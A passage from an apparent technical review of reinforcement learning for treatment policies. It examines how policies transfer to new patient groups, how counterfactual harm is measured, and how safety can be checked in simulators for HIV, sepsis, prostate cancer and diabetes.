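CSRL has no safety limit during this period. Mu and colleagues distinguish their restrictions, which are meant to speed up learning, from the constraints other researchers use to avoid dangerous actions. The unrestricted learner starts by choosing treatments almost at random. A known policy that is wrong for the new group must treat at least 20 patients before the algorithm can drop it. Under the bandit formula, the algorithm may select a very bad policy less often before then, but even a policy that scored 0 on every patient would treat about five of the first 288 if the best learner scored close to 1.

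The algorithm also picks a learner at the start of a course and keeps it until the end. In patients who need drugs for life, a policy that stops the drugs after about 380 days could look successful for the first year, because the drugs reduce the virus. If the virus returned after the drugs stopped, the algorithm would still use the same learner until day 1,000.

The theoretical guarantee does not cover these patients either. It is that, as the number of courses grows without limit, the algorithm will use at least one learner whose restriction allows the best policy more often than it uses any learner whose restriction rules that policy out. This puts no limit on how badly the first hundred patients might do. The proof also assumes that every learner settles on a fixed policy and that the learners able to reach the best policy do reach it. Neither is certain for the neural networks in the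 HIV experiment.

### Transfer without experiments on new patients

Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi (2020), in *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings*, consider two hospitals. One has many patient records and a well-trained policy, and the other has few records and a different mix of patients. The program has to learn a policy for the second hospital from both hospitals' existing records, without treating anyone while it learns.

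The old policy enters as a penalty. In each patient state, the program gives every treatment a score based on the second hospital's data, with the scores adding up to 1. It then penalises policies for straying from the old one, which works out as

weight of treatment a = (score of a)^λ × (old policy's probability of a)^(1 − λ)

and chooses the treatment with the highest weight. Suppose the new data favour a vasopressor by 0.8 to 0.2, but the old policy gives one only 10% of the time. With λ = 0.3, the weights are 0.19 for the drug and 0.57 against it, so the patient does not get it. With λ = 0.7, they are 0.43 and 0.31, and he does.

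The other part is a causal model that fills in outcomes nobody observed. It treats a patient's next state as the state j with the largest value of

log p(j | s, a) + g_j

where p is the chance of that state after treatment a, and the g_j are random numbers standing for everything the model leaves out. From what happened to a patient, the program infers which values of g_j are plausible. It then keeps those values, changes the treatment and works out where the patient would have gone instead. Because the second hospital has few records, the program sometimes uses the first hospital's probabilities when it infers the g_j. It adds the imagined outcomes to the real ones, trains a new policy and repeats the process 50 times.

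For example, a patient stays the same after a treatment that gave him a 50% chance of improving, a 30% chance of staying the same and a 20% chance of getting worse. Under another treatment, the chances would have been 70%, 20% and 10%. According to the model, he could have improved or stayed the same under that treatment, but he could not have got worse, because the chance of getting worse falls by a larger factor than the chance of staying the same. This property is called *counterfactual stability*. It is reasonable, but no data can confirm it, and other causal models would fit the same records but predict different outcomes under the other treatment.

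Killian and colleagues tested the method in a simple sepsis simulator that tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. The treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The reward is 1 if the patient is discharged and −1 if the patient dies. Patients with diabetes are harder to treat because their glucose varies more, and the program is not given data on who has it. The first hospital had 10,000 courses of treatment, 10% of them from patients with diabetes. The second had 2,000, and the share from patients with diabetes ranged from 0% to 100%. The table gives the mean reward in the second hospital when that share was 80%.

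| Policy | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from the second hospital alone | −0.74 |
| Learned from both hospitals' records pooled | −0.48 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −0.39 |
| Penalty only | −0.34 |
| Penalty and causal model, without the first hospital's probabilities | −0.21 |
| Imitation of the second hospital's doctors | −0.21 |
| Full method | −0.15 |
| Learned from the second hospital, with diabetes status known | −0.09 |
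| The simulated doctors | +0.15 |

Every form of transfer beat learning from the second hospital's records alone, and both parts of the method helped. But the full method did only slightly better than imitating the local doctors, which requires no transfer. The doctors did better than all the learned policies, so none of these policies was safe if "safe" means doing no worse than standard care. The doctors had the advantage of knowing who had diabetes, but a policy learned with that knowledge also did much worse than they did.

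A real hospital would also struggle to choose the method's settings. Killian and colleagues tuned λ and the other settings by trying values and checking the true reward in the second hospital's simulator. In a real hospital, this would mean testing candidate policies on the new patients. Similarity between the hospitals would have been a poor guide to the best λ. When both had 10% of patients with diabetes, the best λ was 0.9, which nearly ignores the old policy, but at 80% it was 0.3, which relies on the old policy heavily.

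The hospital could not have used its records to choose a policy either. A standard method for estimating a policy's reward from past data gave a positive estimate for every learned policy in the table, although their true rewards were all negative. It rated the policy learned from pooled records (+0.98) above the full method's (+0.73), and gave +0.64 to the policy learned from the second hospital alone.

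The benefit of transfer also depends on how much data the second hospital has. With 500 courses, transfer did not reliably help, because that was too little data to correct the old policy. The benefit shrank when the second hospital's data were enough to learn a good policy without transfer.

In all these tests, the hospitals differ only in their mix of patients. Patients with diabetes respond the same way at both hospitals, and the first hospital has already treated about a thousand of them. The method assumes this, so the results do not extend to a new group that responds to treatment differently from every known patient.

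### Finding groups in the records

In the methods so far, someone must specify which patients form a group. Chen and colleagues use an algorithm to find the groups. It gives each patient a separate formula for the expected return and penalizes differences between every pair of formulas. The penalty stops growing once two formulas are far apart, so it pulls similar formulas together without doing the same to very different ones. The algorithm then sorts the patients into groups and improves a policy for each group.

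If the penalty is too weak, little information is shared between patients, and if it is too strong, everyone ends up in one group. The theory requires the groups to differ by more than the error in estimating their formulas. With few records, it can therefore be impossible to separate two groups that need different treatments.

Chen and colleagues simulated two groups with opposite rewards for the same patient state, a larger difference than exists between most real groups. Whatever helped one group hurt the other, so a common policy achieved a reward of only 0.002 in both, compared with 0.119 and 0.104 for separate policies.

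They also applied the method to 1,000 intensive care admissions for sepsis. It found two groups, whose policies had estimated returns about 30% better than those of a common policy. But they evaluated the method on groups it had found, using its own estimates. Each admission has only about 13 time steps, but a linear formula with ten patient features and nine treatments has about 90 coefficients. A patient's coefficients for treatments they never had can't be determined from their own records, so those come mostly from other patients.

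The groups may partly reflect which patients survived, since the reward includes a large term for survival. Chen and colleagues illustrate the first group with a patient who died and the second with one who survived. For the patient who died, the group policy strongly favoured a high volume of fluid, and Chen and colleagues call the common policy's milder recommendation dangerous. But the doctors had already given that patient high doses of both fluid and vasopressor. A group that depends on the outcome can't help doctors choose treatment for a newly admitted patient, whose outcome is still unknown.

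Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* that separate policies waste data, because each group learns only from its own records. Their method fits one formula for the return and one policy for all patients, and both take a few extra numbers that describe the individual patient. A penalty pulls each patient's numbers towards the nearest of K group centres. The method can then learn from what patients in different groups have in common. To guard against sparse data, it scores each policy by the lowest return consistent with the records.

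This also reduces the variety of treatment that the records must contain. If the best policy for a group uses a drug that one member never received, the records of members who did can supply the missing data, but at least one member must have received it.

Small groups benefit less because the method maximises the average return, and Miao and colleagues warn that large groups can overwhelm small ones. Their upper bound on a group's shortfall from the best policy is proportional to 1/p, where p is the group's share of patients. For a group with 5% of the patients, it is 20 times the bound on the average shortfall. If doctors already knew who belonged to that group, learning from its records alone would give a bound about 4.5 times tighter. The actual shortfall may be much smaller than these bounds, but a known minority may be better off with its own policy. Group-robust training, which maximises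 the return in the worst-off source, is another way to protect it.

Choosing K is also difficult. In one test, the program had to balance poles on carts of three kinds. On two of the kinds, it kept the pole up for an average of 183 and 226 steps with K = 3, 163 and 193 with K = 5, and only 73 and 121 with K = 2, close to the 66 and 100 of a common policy. Too many groups did less harm than too few in that test, but in another mixture of carts, K = 2 beat K = 4 on all three kinds.

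Miao and colleagues also tested the method on sepsis records, drawing 1,000 admissions at a time from 16,356 patients. It scored highest. The doctors' own decisions scored second, above the method by Chen and colleagues and two methods that learn a common policy. The scores come from a simulator fitted to the same records, so its errors about treatments that patients did not receive affect the scores.

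### When borrowing misleads

The value of another group's data depends on how different the groups are and how many new patients the hospital has already treated. Suppose a drug's benefit varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points, and data from a large known group give an almost exact estimate of that group's average benefit. If the new group's average differs by d points, the old estimate is wrong by about d for the new group. An estimate from n new patients typically has an error of 10/√n. The old estimate is therefore better until n reaches (10/d)², which is 25 patients if the groups differ by 2 points and four if they differ by 5.

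The hospital does not know d. After 25 patients, the typical error in its own estimate is 2 points, as large as the difference it needs to detect. That difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, only after about 100 patients. Between the 25th patient and the 100th, the old estimate is worse than the hospital's own, but the hospital cannot clearly tell this from its data.

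Borrowing a known group's policy for a new group often does no harm. If the drug helps the known group by 8 points and the new one by 6, both should take it. But if it helps one group by 1 point and harms the other by 1, the same 2-point difference means that only one of them should take it. Borrowing is therefore most dangerous when the treatments are close in value for the known group, or when a small change in physiology changes the outcome completely, as it does in the HIV simulator.

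More data from a known group does not help if the records leave out what makes the new group different. In the sepsis experiment, patients with diabetes accounted for 22% of courses in the two hospitals' pooled records, compared with 80% in the second hospital. Ten times as many records from the first hospital would have reduced the pooled share to about 11%. If the records had included diabetes status, the extra data could have improved the estimates for patients with and without diabetes.

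Sometimes part of a policy is safe to reuse for a new group. For example, a schedule that uses only the protease inhibitor could be reused from patients like C for patients like D without any loss, because the two differ only in their response to the other drug. But if the new group's records covered only the protease inhibitor, an algorithm that looks for groups would put both kinds of patient in the same group. It could then give patients like D a policy based on a response to the other drug that they do not have.

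## When a policy is safe for a new group

Before a hospital uses a known group's policy to treat patients from a new group, it has to decide what counts as safe, because a policy can pass one safety test and fail another. No amount of patient data can fully show whether a policy passes the strictest test.

### Four meanings of "safe"

The weakest safety requirement is a good mean return. AT50, the rule for pausing and restarting abiraterone, meets this requirement in the prostate cancer simulator of Xie and colleagues, where it delays progression by an average of 13.8 months compared with continuous treatment.

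A hospital may also require a policy to keep patients out of dangerous states, such as very low blood glucose. A policy can have a good average and still fail to do this. In the blood pressure simulators described earlier, the population policy kept mean pressure within the target range, but pressure was high enough only 53% of the time.

A further requirement is that no group does worse on average than under standard care. AT50 meets this one too, at least when the groups are thirds of the simulated patients, sorted by the share of resistant cells in their tumours:

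| Share of resistant cells | Months without progression, continuous treatment | Months without progression, AT50 | Patients harmed by AT50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 23.92 | 37.28 | 39.9% |
| Middle third | 15.89 | 31.56 | 34.5% |
| Highest third | 7.63 | 19.93 | 10.8% |

Under AT50, each third of the patients, as a group, gains more than a year. But AT50 harms 28.4% of all patients by more than the three-month margin, so it fails the strictest requirement, that no patient does worse than under standard care.

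*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) calls harm to a group on average *interventionist* and harm to individuals *counterfactual*. How much counterfactual harm should matter to a doctor is debatable when she cannot tell in advance which patients a treatment will harm, because she can only choose by averages. But the share of patients harmed still matters to a hospital deciding whether to replace standard care, and to a patient deciding whether to accept the change. Kallus (2022) argues in *What's the Harm?* that a change with no average effect cannot be called harmless, since it may help many people and hurt just as many.

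### Why patient data do not reveal individual harm

A trial gives each patient one treatment, so nobody sees how the same patient would have done on the other. Kallus illustrates the problem with two versions of a website, where half the users shown each version click on a link. The new version may have changed nobody's behavior, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked on the old one from clicking and led everyone else to click. The share of users harmed could be anything from 0% to 50%, and a larger experiment would not narrow the range.

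Kallus proves that data determine the share harmed only in special cases. For almost every kind of patient, either the two policies must choose the same treatment or the outcome must be certain under one of the treatments. Otherwise, the data give only a range. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the survival rates of one kind of patient under the old and new treatments, the limits for a switch to the new treatment are

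lowest possible share harmed = the average of max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) over all kinds of patient

highest possible share harmed = the average of min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁) over all kinds of patient

If a drug raises survival from 60% to 70%, it could harm anywhere from 0% to 30% of patients. Information about the patients can narrow this range. Suppose a blood test divides them into two halves, and the drug raises survival from 90% to 100% in one and from 30% to 40% in the other. Nobody in the first half dies on the drug, so it can harm at most 30% of the second half, which is 15% of all patients.

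The test might instead show that survival falls from 90% to 70% in one half and rises from 30% to 70% in the other. The drug would then harm at least 10% of all patients. If doctors give it only to the half it helps on average, the lower limit on harm returns to zero, but the drug could still harm up to 15% of all patients. A policy that chooses the better treatment for every recognisable group can therefore still harm individuals, and the data cannot show whether it does.

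A simulator can run the same patient through both treatments, which is how Xie and colleagues calculate their harm rate. But when chance affects the outcome, the result depends on an assumption about how the random numbers in the two runs are related. For example, a simulated patient might have a 50% chance of survival on either treatment. If the two runs use separate random numbers, he survives on the old treatment and dies on the new one in 25% of pairs. If they use the same random numbers, this may never happen. Xie and colleagues use the same random numbers, which is sensible, but nobody could confirm this choice from patient records.

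### Penalising harm during training

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to avoid harming individuals. They begin with four imaginary patients who each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery has the better total outcome at both decisions but harms two of the four patients each time. Choosing surgery twice gives a total of 30 points and an average harm rate of 1/2. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 points and an average harm rate of 1/4.

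Their method subtracts a penalty from the outcome at each step:

adjusted reward = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is the chance that a patient in a given state does worse on the chosen treatment than on a fixed reference treatment, and β sets how much the policy gives up to avoid harm. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then trains on the adjusted rewards.

To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues have to assume how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related. They use a *copula*, a formula that combines two distributions into a joint one, with a correlation ρ that the data cannot determine. Suppose the chosen treatment is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes on each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is 24% if ρ = 0, 16% if ρ = 0.5 and 0% if ρ = 1, because everyone then gains exactly 1 point. Li and colleagues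 recommend trying several values of ρ.

They tested the method on HIV treatment records covering 60 months for 8,916 synthetic patients, although they call the data real-world. The table gives their estimates for ρ = 0.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Penalty, β = 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| Penalty, β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |
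| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |

With β = 5, the harm rate falls by 70% and the outcome by 16%. That could be a good exchange, but the estimates have weaknesses. The harm rate of the policy trained without a penalty is 26.8% at all three values of ρ they tried, although by their formula it should change with ρ. They seem to have measured harm at a single value of ρ, so the results do not show how much the harm estimates depend on it. The estimates also weight each month separately, so they describe patients in the condition that past treatment left them in, which may differ from the condition the new policy would produce.

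The harm rate also depends on the choice of reference, which here is one fixed class of drug combinations. Measured against it, the treatment in the records has a harm rate of 38%. A policy that always chose the reference would have a harm rate of zero, even if many patients would have done better on something else. In the surgery example, switching to medication at the second decision must make at least one patient worse off, but this doesn't count as harm because medication is the reference.

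Li and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, the learned policy's harm approaches that of the best policy under the same penalty. This result does not guarantee that harm stays below any particular level. It also depends on the assumed ρ and assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

### An argument for treating the new group

Whichever meaning of safety a hospital adopts, its case for using the policy on a new group has four premises:

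1. The policy was safe for the known groups.
2. The new group lies within the range that the known groups cover.
3. The simulator's equations hold for the new group.
4. The measure of safety fits what matters to patients.

The premise about the equations depends on comparisons between simulators and real patients, which come later. The other three premises can fail even in a perfect simulator.

### Was the policy safe for the known groups?

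The usual evidence is a test on patients who were not part of the training. Suppose the policy harms none of N independent patients. If its true harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Patients tested, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
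| 32 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

N is the number of patients, not courses of treatment, so a thousand courses in nine simulated patients cover only nine sets of hidden parameters. The bound grows if researchers choose among policies after seeing the results. If they test ten policies on the same 32 patients and select one that harmed nobody, the bound rises from 9% to 15%.

A clean result for the whole population may provide little evidence about a small group. If 1% of patients belong to that group, a test on 1,000 people includes about ten of them, and the upper bound for the group is 26%.

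In the prostate study, the policy trained against an adversary in a quarter of months harmed none of 1,000 new simulated patients. An upper bound of about 0.3% on the harm rate is reasonable, but only for patients like those in the test, under the nominal model. When the tumour's dynamics varied at random, the same policy harmed 1.0% of patients, and with a new set of random dynamics it harmed 1.7%, more than five times the bound.

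The average-case policy caused no harm in any of the 32 tumours fitted to real men, but Xie and colleagues had created its training patients by varying the starting points of those same tumours, so the test was not independent. The policy from the wide synthetic population also caused no harm in any of the 32 in the nominal model. This test was closer to independent, although the fitted values also influenced that population's ranges.

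In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) turn this kind of test into a formal guarantee. They draw environments with different hidden parameters and divide them into a training set and a verification set. They train a policy on the training set, then calculate a lower bound on its performance in each verification environment. The lowest of these bounds is the guaranteed performance, and a theorem limits the chance that the policy performs worse than this in a new environment.

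300 verification environments are enough to say with 99% confidence that this chance is at most 2.7%. If the policy's performance in each environment were known exactly, the limit would be 1 − 0.01^(1/300), or 1.5%, by the same formula as for a clean test. The limit is higher because that performance has to be estimated from sampled runs. In six test problems, including a drone in wind and aircraft collision avoidance, the true chance was no more than 0.5%.

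The method also lets the user ignore some of the worst environments. Dropping the five lowest results raises the guaranteed performance but increases the limit on the risk from 2.7% to 5.2%. In medicine, those five might be the patients who most need protection, so a hospital should check who they are before dropping them.

*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presents an earlier method that requires full knowledge of each sampled environment. This requirement is a serious obstacle for real patients, though not for simulated ones, whose parameters the researcher has chosen. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues would not remove the obstacle, because they used up to a million runs in each environment.

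This approach suits perturbed simulators because its guarantee does not weaken as the number of hidden parameters grows. Halving the risk limit takes about twice as many verification patients, whether the model has four hidden parameters or 20. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural network policies as a major barrier to their use. That barrier is now fairly low for new patients from a known simulated population. But the guarantee holds only if new patients come from the same distribution as the verification patients, and patients from a new group may not.

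### Does the new group lie within the range?

In the earlier example with two groups, worst-case training selected treatment Y over treatment X. Now suppose that we add a third group and that standard care scores 0 in every group.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 10 | −20 | 5 |
| Treatment Y | 7 | 4 | −5 |

Treatment Y is safe for groups A and B but not for group C, whose patients would do better on standard care. Treatment X looked dangerous but is safe for C. Worst-case training protects against the worst case in its uncertainty set, and nothing about A and B shows how either treatment would affect C.

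Y does protect any mixture of A and B. If a share p of the new patients belong to A and the rest to B, the mean return under Y is 7p + 4(1 − p), which is never below 4. The uncertainty set of Xu and colleagues extends this protection to patients who resemble one hospital's patients in some features and another hospital's in others. The clinic doesn't need to estimate the mixture, which helps when the proportions differ between hospitals.

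Adding group C to the training set would not solve the problem. Treatment Y would still have the best worst case, but that worst case would now be −5, so no single treatment is safe for all three groups. A safe policy would have to distinguish C from B early enough to give each group a different treatment, or use standard care until it could.

A policy may also be unsafe for a new group whose hidden parameters lie between those of the known groups, because the new group need not be a mixture of them. Suppose half the known patients clear a drug quickly and half slowly, and the policy learns to give the fast group a high dose and the slow group a low dose. A patient who clears the drug at an intermediate rate might get too much or too little.

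Mandal similarly argues that when a policy is learned from records, a performance guarantee for the patients in those records does not apply after the population changes. Worst-case training extends the guarantee only to changes within a stated limit, so someone still has to show that the new group is within that limit.

### Do similar patients have similar returns?

A new group would not have to match a known one exactly if small differences in hidden parameters always led to small differences in return. Xie and colleagues prove two theorems about training on sampled patients and a proposition about similar patients.

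Their first theorem limits how far the trained policy's mean return can fall below the best possible mean return in the population that supplied the training patients. This limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of sampled patients N grows, but it also grows with the square root of the number of possible patient histories. If PSA had only ten possible values, 65 monthly visits would allow about 10⁸⁴ histories. The limit would be informative only with more training patients than that, and they used about a million. The theorem therefore shows that training on enough patients would bring the policy close to the best possible return, but not that a million patients are enough.

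Xie and colleagues say that training generalises if the population is broad enough to contain the patients of interest. But this claim concerns the mean across the population. If a group makes up 1% of the population, its patients could each lose 30 months and the mean would fall by only 0.3 months.

The second theorem avoids counting histories by assuming that returns change gradually with the hidden parameters. This is the source of the N^(−1/d) rate described earlier. The proposition gives conditions under which the assumption holds. Moving from one patient to a similar one must change the starting state, the transition probabilities and the reward by at most L times the difference in their hidden parameters. The change in return is then at most

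L × T × (1 + r(T + 1)/2) × the difference in hidden parameters

where T is the number of decisions and r is the largest reward per decision. With 65 months and a reward of at most 1, the constant is L × 65 × 34 = 2,210L. Suppose L times the difference between two patients is 0.01, so that each monthly transition probability can shift by at most one percentage point. The proposition then allows a loss of 22 months out of 65.

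Most of this possible loss comes from small differences adding up. In any month, there is up to a 1% chance that the two patients' states diverge, and the proposition assumes that this could lose all the remaining months. Over the course, this adds up to 20.8 months, and differences in the starting state and the reward add 0.65 each. The dynamics would have to agree to within about 0.0014 to keep the possible loss below three months, the margin that Xie and colleagues use for harm. Even that would not show that the policy still beats standard care, because the return under standard care can also change.

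The proposition does not cover the prostate simulator. It measures changes in the transition probabilities by total variation, and in this simulator each patient has only one possible next state. If one patient has α = 6 and another has α = 6.001, their tumours next month will differ very slightly, but all the probability moves from one outcome to the other. The total variation distance is therefore 1, however small the difference between the patients, and no finite L satisfies the condition. The starting states have the same problem.

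The reward does not change gradually either, because it drops from 1 to 0 when the tumour crosses the 20% limit. The proposition also requires the same state to give the same measurement in every patient. However, the policy sees PSA relative to its pretreatment value, which depends on the patient's starting tumour.

The second theorem does not apply directly either. For a policy that always makes the same choice after the same history, a simulated patient's return is a whole number of months, so as the parameters change it either stays the same or jumps by at least one month. The evidence that these policies generalise therefore comes from the test on 1,000 new simulated patients, not from the second theorem or the proposition.

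Random variation from month to month could make the proposition useful for a different simulator. Suppose next month's tumour size varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5%, and a small change in α shifts its average by 0.1%. The distributions before and after the change then overlap almost completely, with a total variation distance of about 0.008. By the same formula, though, this distance alone would allow a loss of almost 17 months.

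In the HIV simulator, similarity between patients is an even weaker reason to trust a policy, because a policy that stops the drugs can have very different returns in two patients whose killer cells respond only slightly differently.

### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

A doctor cannot see a patient's hidden parameters, so she would need some other sign that he lies outside the range the policy was trained for. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a systematic review, found that scores for predicting deterioration tended to perform worse at new hospitals than in the training cohort, often notably worse. These scores only predict outcomes, but a treatment policy used at a new hospital would be subject to the same change of patients.

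One approach is to check for unusual measurements. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a study that trained a separate *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct patient data, on each hospital's records. A large reconstruction error suggests that the patient differs from those in the records. Other methods flag patients for whom a model's predictions are uncertain. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested many of these methods on health records with realistic groups of unfamiliar patients, and almost none gave convincing results.

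Measurements alone also miss patients who look ordinary but respond differently, such as the two HIV patients who differ under only one drug. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for unfamiliar transitions instead. It learns which next states usually follow each state and action, then raises an alarm when the observed change fits poorly, at a confidence level set in advance. Such a detector could catch the difference between the two HIV patients, but only after both had taken the drug and the difference was large enough to measure.

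In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on six robot and game tasks. They recommend a fairly simple one that predicts the next state from the current state and action, compares the prediction error with the usual error at that point in the task, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. In their tests, averaging improved detection more than taking the action into account, which helped only slightly.

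They also found that eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in normal runs under the usual scoring method, which compares readings after a fault with earlier readings from the same run. Prediction errors often drift as a run goes on. The same mistake would be easy to make in medicine. Even a typical patient's tumour differs between the third and 30th months of treatment, so a fair test compares a patient in the 30th month with other patients at the same point.

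Even good detectors would be hard to use with monthly cancer visits. The detector with the best overall score in that comparison flagged about 13% of normal steps when set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. If that rate held over 65 visits, a typical patient would have about eight false alarms. Averaging over 20 visits would take more than a year and a half, longer than the 16 months that simulated patients on continuous abiraterone last before progression. Averaging would be more manageable for HIV decisions made five days apart, since 20 of them cover 100 days.

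An alarm also does not show that the policy is dangerous for the patient. *CURE-OOD* (2026) compared how easily detectors recognised 16 changes in medical data with how much each change reduced the accuracy of survival predictions. For one detector, the correlation was only 0.26, or 0.05 by rank. Some changes that were harder to detect reduced accuracy much more than some obvious ones. In the three-group example, a detector might correctly flag group C, but the alarm would not show whether to give X, Y or standard care.

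*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) proposes withholding a group of patients from training and checking whether the detector flags them. A perturbed simulator suits this test because a researcher can withhold any range of a hidden parameter and also measure how much the policy harms the withheld patients. That would show whether the detector flags the patients the policy would harm, and whether it does so early enough to prevent the harm.

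Yan and Shen (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, require their sepsis policy to keep patients within combinations of condition and treatment that clinical records support, and to respect safety limits. This restriction is sensible for patients like those in the records. It offers less protection to a new group whose measurements and treatments resemble those in the records but who respond differently.

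### Does the measure fit what matters to patients?

A policy can meet a hospital's chosen safety measure and still be bad for patients. A harm rate from the HIV simulator, for example, would leave out the other illnesses that became more common during treatment interruptions in the SMART trial.

The definition of a bad outcome can also change the conclusion, as the two definitions of progression did in the prostate study. A doctor would need to know which definition matches the risk to the patient.

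The period over which researchers compare treatments matters as much. Li and colleagues compare outcomes after each decision. If the outcome were next month's tumour size, every rest from abiraterone could count as harm, even in a patient who gains years from the rests. Xie and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole courses of treatment, which is better for diseases in which a treatment's benefit comes late.

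A harm rate also ignores how large the harm is. With a three-month margin, a patient who loses four months counts the same as one who loses 40, and one who loses two months is not counted. Li and colleagues offer a second measure, the *harm value*, which is the average loss across all patients, counting those who are not harmed as zero. Together with the harm rate, it distinguishes a policy that harms many patients slightly from one that harms a few severely.

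Neither measure shows how a treatment causes harm. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) proposes separating the harm a treatment causes directly from the harm it causes through an intermediate effect. This could help a doctor who can treat the intermediate effect, for example by managing a drug's effect on blood pressure instead of stopping the drug.

Patients may also disagree about what counts as harm. Some men with prostate cancer might accept progression four months earlier in return for a year without abiraterone, but the harm rate would count them as harmed. Others might want to delay progression as long as possible. Changing the simulator can't settle this, so the hospital would have to ask its patients before choosing how to measure harm.

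## Safety measured on unseen simulated patients, and checks during treatment

A hospital that has chosen a measure of safety can build it into training. *Constrained reinforcement learning* gives every step a cost as well as a reward, then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the expected total cost within a limit d:

maximise the expected sum of γᵗ × reward, subject to: the expected sum of γᵗ × cost ≤ d

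A common method subtracts a multiple of the safety cost from the reward and raises the multiple while the policy's average cost exceeds a set limit. Because the limit is on the average, a policy with a cost of 50 on nine days and 500 on the tenth meets a limit of 100. The limit also applies only to the patients used in training.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether policies trained in this way stay safe for new patients with diabetes. They treat low glucose as more dangerous than high glucose. When glucose is steady, their cost function penalizes a level 30 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) below the safe range about 16 times as heavily as one 30 mg/dL above it.

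### Eight algorithms and nine unseen patients

The main outcome measure is *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the internationally agreed target as at least 70%, with strict limits on time below 70 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

Kwon and colleagues compared eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes without one. For each condition, they trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults. Every five minutes, a policy could recommend insulin or food, in addition to any background insulin, which it did not control. They trained each policy on a single virtual patient for five million decisions, or about 47 years of simulated treatment. They then tested it for seven days on the nine other virtual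 patients in the same age group, with no further learning.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
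| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Seven algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range, or two to three hours a day. PCPO gained two points, but its policies had not learned to control glucose even in the patients they trained on, so their performance had little room to fall. Kwon and colleagues call this a training failure. PCPO's test runs also took a fifth as much computing time as the others, perhaps because many ended early. The simulator stops a run when glucose falls below 10 mg/dL or rises above 600.

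The other seven algorithms still averaged more than 70% time in range in unseen patients, so they met that part of the clinical target. But an average over nine patients can be high even if one did very badly, and time in range counts a dangerous low the same as a mild high. A risk index that penalises lows more heavily rose by between 36% and 80% for these seven.

### How much of the loss comes from training on one patient?

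Training on a varied simulated population, as in the prostate study, might have prevented part of the loss. The benchmark cannot show whether it would have, because Kwon and colleagues trained every policy on one patient to imitate a clinic with little data.

Some of the loss may occur because the first virtual patient in each age group is easier to treat than the other nine, rather than because of training. To check, researchers could train a policy on each test patient and measure how much better it does on that patient than the policy trained on the first patient.

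*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) makes a similar comparison. After 30 days of training on one virtual adult, its insulin controller kept that adult's blood glucose in range 91.3% of the time. When the controller was trained on two other adults instead, the figure was 88.9%. This drop of 2.4 percentage points is much smaller than the losses in the benchmark, but it was measured on only one patient, and the controller had its own safety check.

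Training on more patients alone would probably not be enough. The policies in the benchmark receive no record of how the patient responded to earlier doses, so they are unlikely to detect that a patient is unusually sensitive to insulin. Training them on a varied population might just make them more cautious with everyone.

### A sepsis policy that did carry over

An earlier policy trained on one type of patient worked on almost all the others. In *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018), Petersen, Yang and colleagues simulated sepsis as a grid of immune and blood vessel cells that communicate through 12 cytokines (signalling proteins). Each type of patient has its own combination of five parameters, including the size of the initial injury, the invasiveness of the microbe and the patient's resilience.

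They trained the policy on one patient type with 46% mortality when untreated, then tested it on 500 types, with 50 simulated patients of each. Mortality across the 500 types fell from 46.0% to 0.8%, though the abstract gives the untreated average as 49%. Nobody died in 460 of the types, mortality fell in another 39, and it stayed the same in one. The limits on individual harm given earlier imply that at most 0.8% of these patients could have died because of the policy.

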